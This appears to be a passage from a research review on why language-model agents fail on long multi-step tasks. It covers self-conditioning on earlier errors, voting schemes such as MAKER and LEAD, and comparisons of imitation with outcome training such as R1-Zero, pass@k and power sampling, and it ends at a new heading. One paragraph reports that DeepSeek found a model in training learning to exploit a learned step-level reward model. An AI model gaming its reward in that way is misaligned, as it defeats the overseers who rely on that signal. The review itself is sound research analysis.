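An agent can fail at a long task because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues separate the two by defining *planning* as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and *execution* as carrying them out. In their example, an agent that books flights might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Even with this plan and all the facts in its context, the agent can lose track of what it has found.

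Since 2025, several groups have given models the plan and tested only how well they execute it. These experiments are the most direct test of whether errors build up as the number of steps grows.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. The word was the whole plan for that turn, so the model did not have to do any planning.

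All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If accuracy per turn stayed constant at $p$, the chance of completing $t$ turns would be $p^t$, and a 50% chance of completing 15 turns would correspond to an accuracy of about 95.5%. Qwen3-32B started well above that, but its accuracy fell as the task went on. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

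Models that only looked up words, or only added pairs of numbers, stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping track of the total while looking up the numbers.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because it was filling up with the model's mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

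Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more mistakes the researchers put into the history, the more new ones the models made, and size didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

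Imitation training is a plausible explanation, because a model that has learned to predict the most likely continuation of a text may continue a record full of errors with more errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found something similar in small models that call software tools. When the record showed a failed call and its error message, the models wrote exactly the same call again on 19% of test items, compared with 0% before the failure.

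Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning used to train this kind of reasoning makes models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns.

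The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights whether its reasoning mode is on or off, so both results come from the same training. Asking Gemma3, a family of Google models, to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Teaching self-correction by imitation is also difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of thought and trained models to correct them. The models did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and those that noticed their own mistakes often repeated them.

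Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't process four. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the same company trained from V3's base model with reinforcement learning, processed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 processed 2,176. The gap between V3 and R1 combines the effects of outcome training and written reasoning, because V3 had to answer without writing out any steps. Other models without reasoning training did much better once they could write steps.

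Reasoning models can still fail on long procedures. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models, most of them reasoning models, complete instructions for a series of arithmetic operations. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some procedures multiplied at every step, which can produce enormous numbers, so later steps were sometimes harder than the first. Many failures were missing answers or unfinished work. After giving a wrong answer, a model almost never went on to give the right one.

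Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate describes such failures poorly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks with three reasoning models, and a formula with two adjustable parameters fitted most of the results much better. In their account, small inaccuracies in how the network attends to earlier text gradually accumulate until it produces a wrong token. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and drops on longer ones, which can be mistaken for a sudden collapse of reasoning.

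### Clearing or correcting the record

Developers can reduce self-conditioning without retraining a model if they hide most of its history. Gemma3-12B kept a running total for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and shorter histories worked better. The model could do without the earlier turns because the last total contained everything it needed from them.

Even a short history can contain a mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number each record. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's replies to the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct value came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.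 But in another test, irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run.

Agents that act on the world have a further problem, because deleting a mistake from the record doesn't undo it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents midway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, after they had entered a wrong value. A new model then took over. With a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, it got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the score fell from 50% to 44%.

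In the iron review, a scaffold could safely drop an abandoned line of reasoning from its notes. But if the model has already added an unsuitable trial to the table of included studies, the scaffold needs to keep a note of it until somebody removes the trial.

### One call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined isolated steps with voting. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

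MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. The software gives the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model sees no other history.
2. The model works out one move and writes down the move and the resulting position.
3. The software discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format, since both suggest that the model was confused.
4. The software repeats the same request until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.
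5. The winning position goes into the request for the next move.

The strategy is short. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk.

### The voting formula

Suppose that each reply is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the correct answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, it has $j+k$ votes. A particular sequence of such votes has probability

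$$p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^j.$$

Now swap every correct vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a correct one. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

$$(1-p)^{j+k}p^{\,j}.$$

The original sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $j$ is. Every sequence that ends in a correct decision has a mirror image that ends in a wrong one, so these are also the overall odds that voting picks the correct answer. The probability of a correct decision is therefore

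$$q=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the probability of getting all $t$ moves right is $q^t$.

The full puzzle takes $t=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. With a step accuracy of 0.99 and no voting, the model would make a mistake about once every 100 moves and have practically no chance of finishing. With $k=3$, the odds against a wrong decision are $99^3$, or 970,299 to 1. That means an average of about 1.08 wrong decisions over the whole puzzle, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-1.08}$, or 34%. With $k=4$, the odds are about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect solution is 99%.

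This improvement adds only about one vote per move. The average number of votes per move is roughly $k/(2p-1)$, which rises from about 3.1 to 4.1. At this step accuracy, increasing $k$ by one lets the system handle a task 99 times as long with the same reliability.

The method needs small steps because it compares whole replies. At the same accuracy per step, a 500-move reply would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time, and collecting enough matching replies would take a huge number of calls.

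### The million-move run

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without the extended reasoning of models like R1. It made errors about as often as more advanced models and cost much less. Excluding unusually long replies, about one in 1,000 was wrong. The team set $k$ to 3 and discarded replies longer than 750 tokens. MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right, and voting settled the great majority of them within a few rounds.

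Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2. Some replies treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal because disk 2 was on top. In the examples that Meyerson and colleagues published, one of these replies put disk 13 at the start of the list and another put it at the end. These counted as different answers, so the votes for the illegal move were split, and the correct answer eventually won.

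If most replies had made that mistake and written it in the same way, more voting would have made the wrong decision more certain. The formula works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step and errors are nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice, which is encouraging, but step 10,241 shows that such a sample can miss a rare difficult position. Discarding suspicious replies helped keep errors independent. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce.

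People had also supplied the strategy and decided that each step should be one move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to find out how long a language model could go on without an error.

The experiment is only partial evidence for imitation. Voting raised reliability without any information about outcomes, which favors systems built from imitated steps. But OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, so gpt-4.1-mini was not trained by imitation alone. Meyerson and colleagues did not test a base model, and the result doesn't show whether imitation alone would make each step accurate enough for voting to work.

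### Why voting helped so little with the running total

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting. They had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would, and kept the most common answer. This was only marginally better than a single answer and much worse than a chain of thought.

This is probably because each voter in MAKER received only the current position, while Gemma3's voters all received the same long history, including any earlier mistakes. If that history led them all to make the same error, their votes were not independent.

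Gemma3 also had to give its total immediately, whereas gpt-4.1-mini wrote a few lines of reasoning before each move. In one of the voting tests, the model had to add two numbers per turn, which none of the models could do reliably without writing out steps. A majority vote can't correct a wrong answer when it is the model's most likely one. Voting works well for removing occasional errors from steps a model can already do.

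### When the same steps keep going wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which isolated steps and voting stop working. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers face each other on a row of $2n+1$ cells, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, which is only 195 for $n=13$. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a complete strategy.

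Asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for many at once, but errors were concentrated in a few "hard steps". OpenAI's o4-mini could be wrong more than half the time on these steps, although it was almost never wrong on most others. For the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, its error rate on any single step was at most 8% with up to 12 disks.

On the hard steps, the model usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one checker from a long row of red ones. Different steps were hard for different models, so a mixture of models might do better. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest giving each checker its own number, as the disks have in the Tower of Hanoi. Step size can therefore matter less than how the scaffold writes down the state.

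Their own solution, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), gives the model slightly more context when it needs it:

1. The model proposes the next move several times, in separate calls. If all the proposals agree, the software accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence gives one vote for the current move.
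4. This continues until one answer is ahead by three votes.

Starting earlier helps because a step can be harder when the model starts there than when it reaches that step partway through a sequence. For example, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The table shows the share of puzzles that o4-mini solved, from 50 runs each, and the approximate number of tokens per attempt on the largest puzzle.

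| Method | $n=11$ (143 moves) | $n=12$ (168 moves) | $n=13$ (195 moves) | Tokens at $n=13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 460,000 |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

The extra context helped a lot, but it was expensive. LEAD also relies on disagreement among proposals to detect hard steps. On the 323-move version, GPT-5.2's proposals often agreed on a wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of proposals to 70 per step. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles.

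LEAD makes a wrong move less likely, but it can't undo one that the software has accepted. To recover, the system would have to notice the mistake later and go back. This is possible in many ordinary tasks, where the person or agent may get several chances to notice a mistake.

### Carrying the state through 196 tool calls

MAKER's software kept track of the puzzle for the model. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model could do this itself. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b calculate an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text. The calculation updates four large numbers over 64 rounds, and any mistake almost certainly makes the result wrong.

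Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, it got the correct result in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. Under the simple formula, that would mean about one error in 400 calls. Pai and Xian excluded another 71 runs that never produced a result, partly because these included development runs they had stopped. If all 71 counted as failures, the success rate would be 20%.

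When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, runs typically looped or stopped within the first 24 calls, and moving the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help. This is nearly the opposite of the running-total test, where hiding the history improved accuracy. There, the model needed only the latest total to continue, but here it had to follow a long procedure as well as copy numbers. The model may also have relied on its reasoning appearing in the same place as in training.

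In a harder version, separate copies of the model replaced the arithmetic tools, and three of them voted on each calculation, which removed most of the arithmetic mistakes. Most failures occurred because the main model miscopied a number, repeated a call or left one out. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. Voting could not prevent these skips, but a scaffold that counted the rounds would have.

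### Finding the plan

None of these models had to work out what to do. Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on this by having gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones. Copies of the model proposed ways to divide each problem and combine the answers, and other copies voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model found these decompositions itself, but it didn't have to invent a method, because textbooks explain how to break up a multiplication.

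*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined planning and execution separately in more realistic tasks. Models chose among four ways of organising a plan, such as following a fixed list of steps or searching among alternatives. Software for carrying out each kind of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a set of real programming problems. The models did not reliably choose the best kind of plan.

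The iron review would be difficult to run like the Tower of Hanoi. Several copies of a model could vote on whether a trial used a placebo, because there are only a few possible answers. But they would rarely write the same search query or summary, so the software would need a way to decide which replies meant the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge this, although its judgements could also be wrong.

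The review's plan also depends on which trials are found. If no suitable trials remain, there may be several reasonable ways to broaden the question, so nobody could write the whole strategy into the prompt in advance.

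## Imitation and outcome training compared on short problems with checkable answers

Researchers can measure what outcome training adds by comparing a base model with a copy trained on outcomes. They can then try to bring the base model up to the copy's level by other means, such as better prompts, repeated sampling or imitation. If one of these works, the base model already had most of what it needed. Almost all of these comparisons use mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers.

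The best-known outcome-trained model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program compared the answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave one reward for a correct result and another for the right format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

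The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

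Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, who get three hours for 15 problems. The model also learned to write much longer chains of thought, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

In 2023 Christiano had expected end-to-end optimisation to make at most a marginal difference, but on these problems it made a very large one. Some of the gain may have come simply from fixing rambling answers and wrong formats, which are common when a base model is given a bare prompt. DeepSeek-V3, trained from the same base with conventional fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. Christiano had also expected such models to go on reasoning in understandable steps. R1-Zero mostly did, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained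 its successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, and the reward slightly lowered performance.

### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether outcome training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They measured this using pass@k, with k up to the hundreds.

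If a base model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is $1-0.99^{256}$, or 92%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% therefore increases pass@1 sixtyfold, but increases pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

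A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics set, in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Results were similar on programming problems, where a lucky guess will not pass the tests.

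Yue and colleagues concluded that outcome training had made good answers more frequent without making new kinds of reasoning possible. Frequency matters a great deal for long tasks. If a job consists of two problems in a row, and the base model solves each in 1% of attempts, it would finish the job once in 10,000 attempts, unless something checked the first answer before it started the second. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time would finish the job 36% of the time.

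### Training that extends a model's reach

Other training methods may extend the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve tasks that their base models failed even with many attempts, according to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because it also relied on a teacher, this is weaker evidence about what rewards can do alone.

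Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied when outcome training fails to get started. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% probability of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A denser reward, which measured how close the output came to the quotation, could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced.

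The researchers could measure that distance only because they already knew the quotation. With a real problem, nobody has the answer yet, so somebody would have to recognise partial progress without it.

The debate is partly about which problems a base model should count as able to solve. A model that gives every token some small probability could in principle write any solution, so the answer always depends on how many attempts the model is allowed.

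### Power sampling

Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a better single answer from a base model without any checker. If outcome training mainly makes likely answers even likelier, they reasoned, a sampling method should be able to do the same. They raised the probability $p(x)$ of each complete answer $x$ to a power and rescaled:

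$$p_{\text{power}}(x)\propto p(x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=4.$$

An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, and B leads to two with a probability of 30% each. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each first token to the fourth power, which gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.6^4$, so it starts with A 16% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which gives A $0.4^4$ and B $0.3^4+0.3^4$. It starts with A 61% of the time because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

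Exact rescaling would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du avoided this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software calculates how much likelier the new text is than the old one under the power distribution, with a correction for how easily the model would have proposed each. If this ratio is at least 1, the new text replaces the old. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the ratio.
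4. After ten such rewrites, the model starts the next block. It stops when the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3%, while the GRPO-trained model, which had trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. Power sampling also preserved more of the base model's variety, so it did better than the GRPO-trained model when each had several attempts.

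For answers averaging 679 tokens, the method required the model to generate almost nine times as much text as usual. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 40 for a 3,072-token answer. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made the method up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model was uncertain. Accuracy was similar or better, but they tested it on the same kinds of short problem and kept the 3,072-token limit.

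### Why power sampling failed on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and allowed 8,192 tokens per answer. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

Power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones. Always choosing the most likely next token scored 16.7% and 13.3%, and the trained model scored about 23% on both. A variant of power sampling that rewrote text only where the trained model was likely to differ from the base model scored 9.8% across all 120 problems.

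Both groups also used MATH500, which helps explain the disagreement:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Karan and Du) | Qwen3-4B-Base (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | not reported |
| Lower-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| After outcome training | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Much of Karan and Du's improvement came from lowering the temperature. Power sampling scored 5.8 points higher than low-temperature sampling in their experiment and 2.4 points higher in the other. In the other experiment, it also didn't make more problems solvable, since with eight attempts per problem it solved 400 of the 500 at least once, compared with 408 for standard sampling.

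The trained models were also quite different. Karan and Du's model wrote answers of 671 tokens on MATH500, hardly longer than the base model's 600. On AIME, the model trained by Zhang and colleagues wrote 6,504 tokens on average, twice as many as its base, and used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3. It had apparently learned to check its work much more. Making a base model's likely answers more likely wouldn't necessarily produce this change.

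The sampler also works less well on long answers. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks at the longer token limit, so each block could be 512 tokens long but still got only ten rewrites. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Smaller blocks or more rewrites might have helped, but would have taken more compute.

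Majority voting, a much cruder method, did better. Averaged over the four years in Zhang and colleagues' results, the most common of 16 base-model answers was right for 16.7% of the problems, compared with 19.3% for a single answer from the trained model. Voting needs no checker, so with 16 attempts the base model could recover perhaps 70% of the gain from training by itself on this test. That estimate is rough because 16.7% is only 20 problems. Voting also raised the trained model's score, to 25.8%.

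### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that made the trained model better. They ran both models on the same text and let the base model sample each token as usual, except where the two models had different most likely next tokens. In those places, they inserted the trained model's choice.

These insertions made up about 4% of the tokens. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from outcome training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

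A borrowed token can affect everything after it, so the 4% figure understates the trained model's influence. The combined answers were almost as long as the trained model's, and all began with its usual opening, "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. The later insertions added another 5.2 points.

One of the problems shows what the base model was missing. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

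$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. In the example Zhang and colleagues published, the base model missed the overlap. The trained model and the combination both checked for it and got the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed rules that a scaffold could use to make a base model check its work more often, and these made results worse. Forcing "Wait" wherever a section heading followed a formula lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Another rule inserted the word whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Most of the replacements that helped were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or visible signs of reflection.

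The base model could therefore do most of the work, including the checks, if something steered it at the right moments. In this experiment, a model trained on outcomes did the steering, and it also had to run at every step. A scaffold built only from imitated steps would need another source of steering.

The combination also bears on the pass@k debate. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of problems, against 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model had lost some of the base model's variety, but its individual choices were still useful when combined with that variety.

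### How the comparison depends on the number of attempts

Sun and colleagues measured how many attempts a base model needs to match its outcome-trained version, using model pairs from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection. On MATH500, they gave both versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same sampling settings and number of attempts. With one, two or four attempts, the trained model did better under all 24 settings. With eight attempts, the base model matched or beat it under two settings, and with 16 it did so under 13.

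They then let the base model use a different sampling method and more attempts than the trained model. The number it needed roughly followed

$$N_{\text{base}}\approx \alpha\,N_{\text{trained}}^{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the model and the test, and $\beta$ on the kind of test. On MATH500, $\beta$ was about 0.6. If the trained model goes from one attempt to 16, the base model then needs only about five times as many attempts as before to keep up. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, $\beta$ was about 1, so the base model would need 16 times as many.

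For Qwen2.5-7B, this rule predicted the trained model's scores to within 3.4 percentage points on average. It did nearly as well on three models that other groups had trained. It was much less reliable on AIME, which had few problems. The average error there reached 12.5 points when the model was allowed up to 256 attempts. Sun and colleagues limit their conclusions to the training methods and durations they tested, which do not include prolonged training.

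All of these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Voting, which picks the most common answer, doesn't always score nearly as high. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. GPT-4o is not a base model, but the result shows that voting helps little when a model's wrong answers tend to agree.

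Outcome training therefore adds little for someone who has a reliable checker and can make hundreds of attempts, but it adds a lot for someone who needs the first answer to be right, as in the iron review.

### Imitating an outcome-trained teacher

DeepSeek also tested imitation directly. It used R1, which combined outcome training with some fine-tuning on examples, to generate 800,000 samples, and trained smaller models to reproduce them. These students had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek applied more than 10,000 steps of outcome training to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

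| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation outperformed outcome training by a wide margin, and it also let the students solve problems that their base models could not. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, which was not true of the models trained on outcomes.

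These results show how well imitation works with the right demonstrations. The students imitated the chains of thought of a much larger model that had learned through outcome training when to check a result or abandon an approach. DeepSeek found that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, which could explain why fine-tuning on them can hold a model back.

People could record their thinking more fully, but it would be hard to collect enough records. If a person took 15 minutes over each sample, as WebGPT's contractors did over each demonstration, 800,000 samples would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A smaller number of excellent human records might be enough, but DeepSeek's experiment doesn't test this.

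In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt itself, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it gets little of in ordinary distillation, where it learns from texts that the teacher wrote. The method is close to DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. The student gets guidance on each token, whereas outcome training would give it one score for the whole answer.

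This process doesn't require a program to check the student's answers, but a teacher trained on outcomes still passes information from that training to the student. The teacher must be a model, because no person can state probabilities for thousands of successive tokens.

A fairer test of imitation would use a teacher with no outcome training. For instance, a base model could learn to reproduce the majority answers of 16 copies of itself, which would resemble a round of iterated amplification. If repeated rounds improved the model until it matched R1-Zero, that would be strong evidence that composing imitated steps can work as well as outcome training.

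### Rewarding steps or final answers

Before R1-Zero, feedback on individual steps looked like the more promising way to train models in mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that models made fewer faulty steps when they learned from steps written by humans. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found an advantage in accuracy as well. For each problem in the MATH dataset, a model wrote many solutions and a reward model picked one. A reward model trained on judgements of each step picked correct solutions more often than one trained only on final results, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

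OpenAI's comparison was about choosing among finished solutions. DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models for large-scale training, but gave them up. It had trouble defining a step and judging whether each step was correct, and it found that a model in training would learn to exploit a learned reward model. It still considered these reward models useful for ranking solutions.

This is a setback for process-based reinforcement learning, which Christiano had hoped would be competitive. But mathematics is an unfavourable test for it, because checking the final answer takes almost no effort. Where nobody can check the result, judging the steps may be the only option.

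### What the base models had already read

These experiments treat the base model as a product of imitating people, but its training data may also include text written by models. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding such text. It later found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that the training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces. When a recent base model solves a hard problem on its two-hundredth attempt, it may be drawing on text from a model trained on outcomes.

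To check whether outcome training depends on such text, DeepSeek repeated it with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, versus 7.9% for a conventionally fine-tuned version. Outcome training can therefore work without traces from o1 or its successors, though the model's training data could still have included answers from earlier chatbots, which had also been through some reinforcement learning. The starting model also matters, since other small models barely improved in DeepSeek's early trials.

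The problems are also short by human standards. Competitors get an average of 12 minutes for each AIME problem. R1 may write thousands of tokens to solve one, but everything it needs is in the question, nothing changes while it works, and a program can check the answer immediately. DeepSeek did little outcome training on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. That gap is about seven points, compared with 41 on AIME.

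## Imitation and outcome training compared on long tasks with tools

Unlike a model solving a competition problem, an agent in a Linux terminal changes files, must deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes, and may need hundreds of commands to finish a task. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far of imitation and outcome training on such tasks. They trained one model in two stages and tested it after each stage with the same scaffold.

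### Two stages of training on terminal tasks

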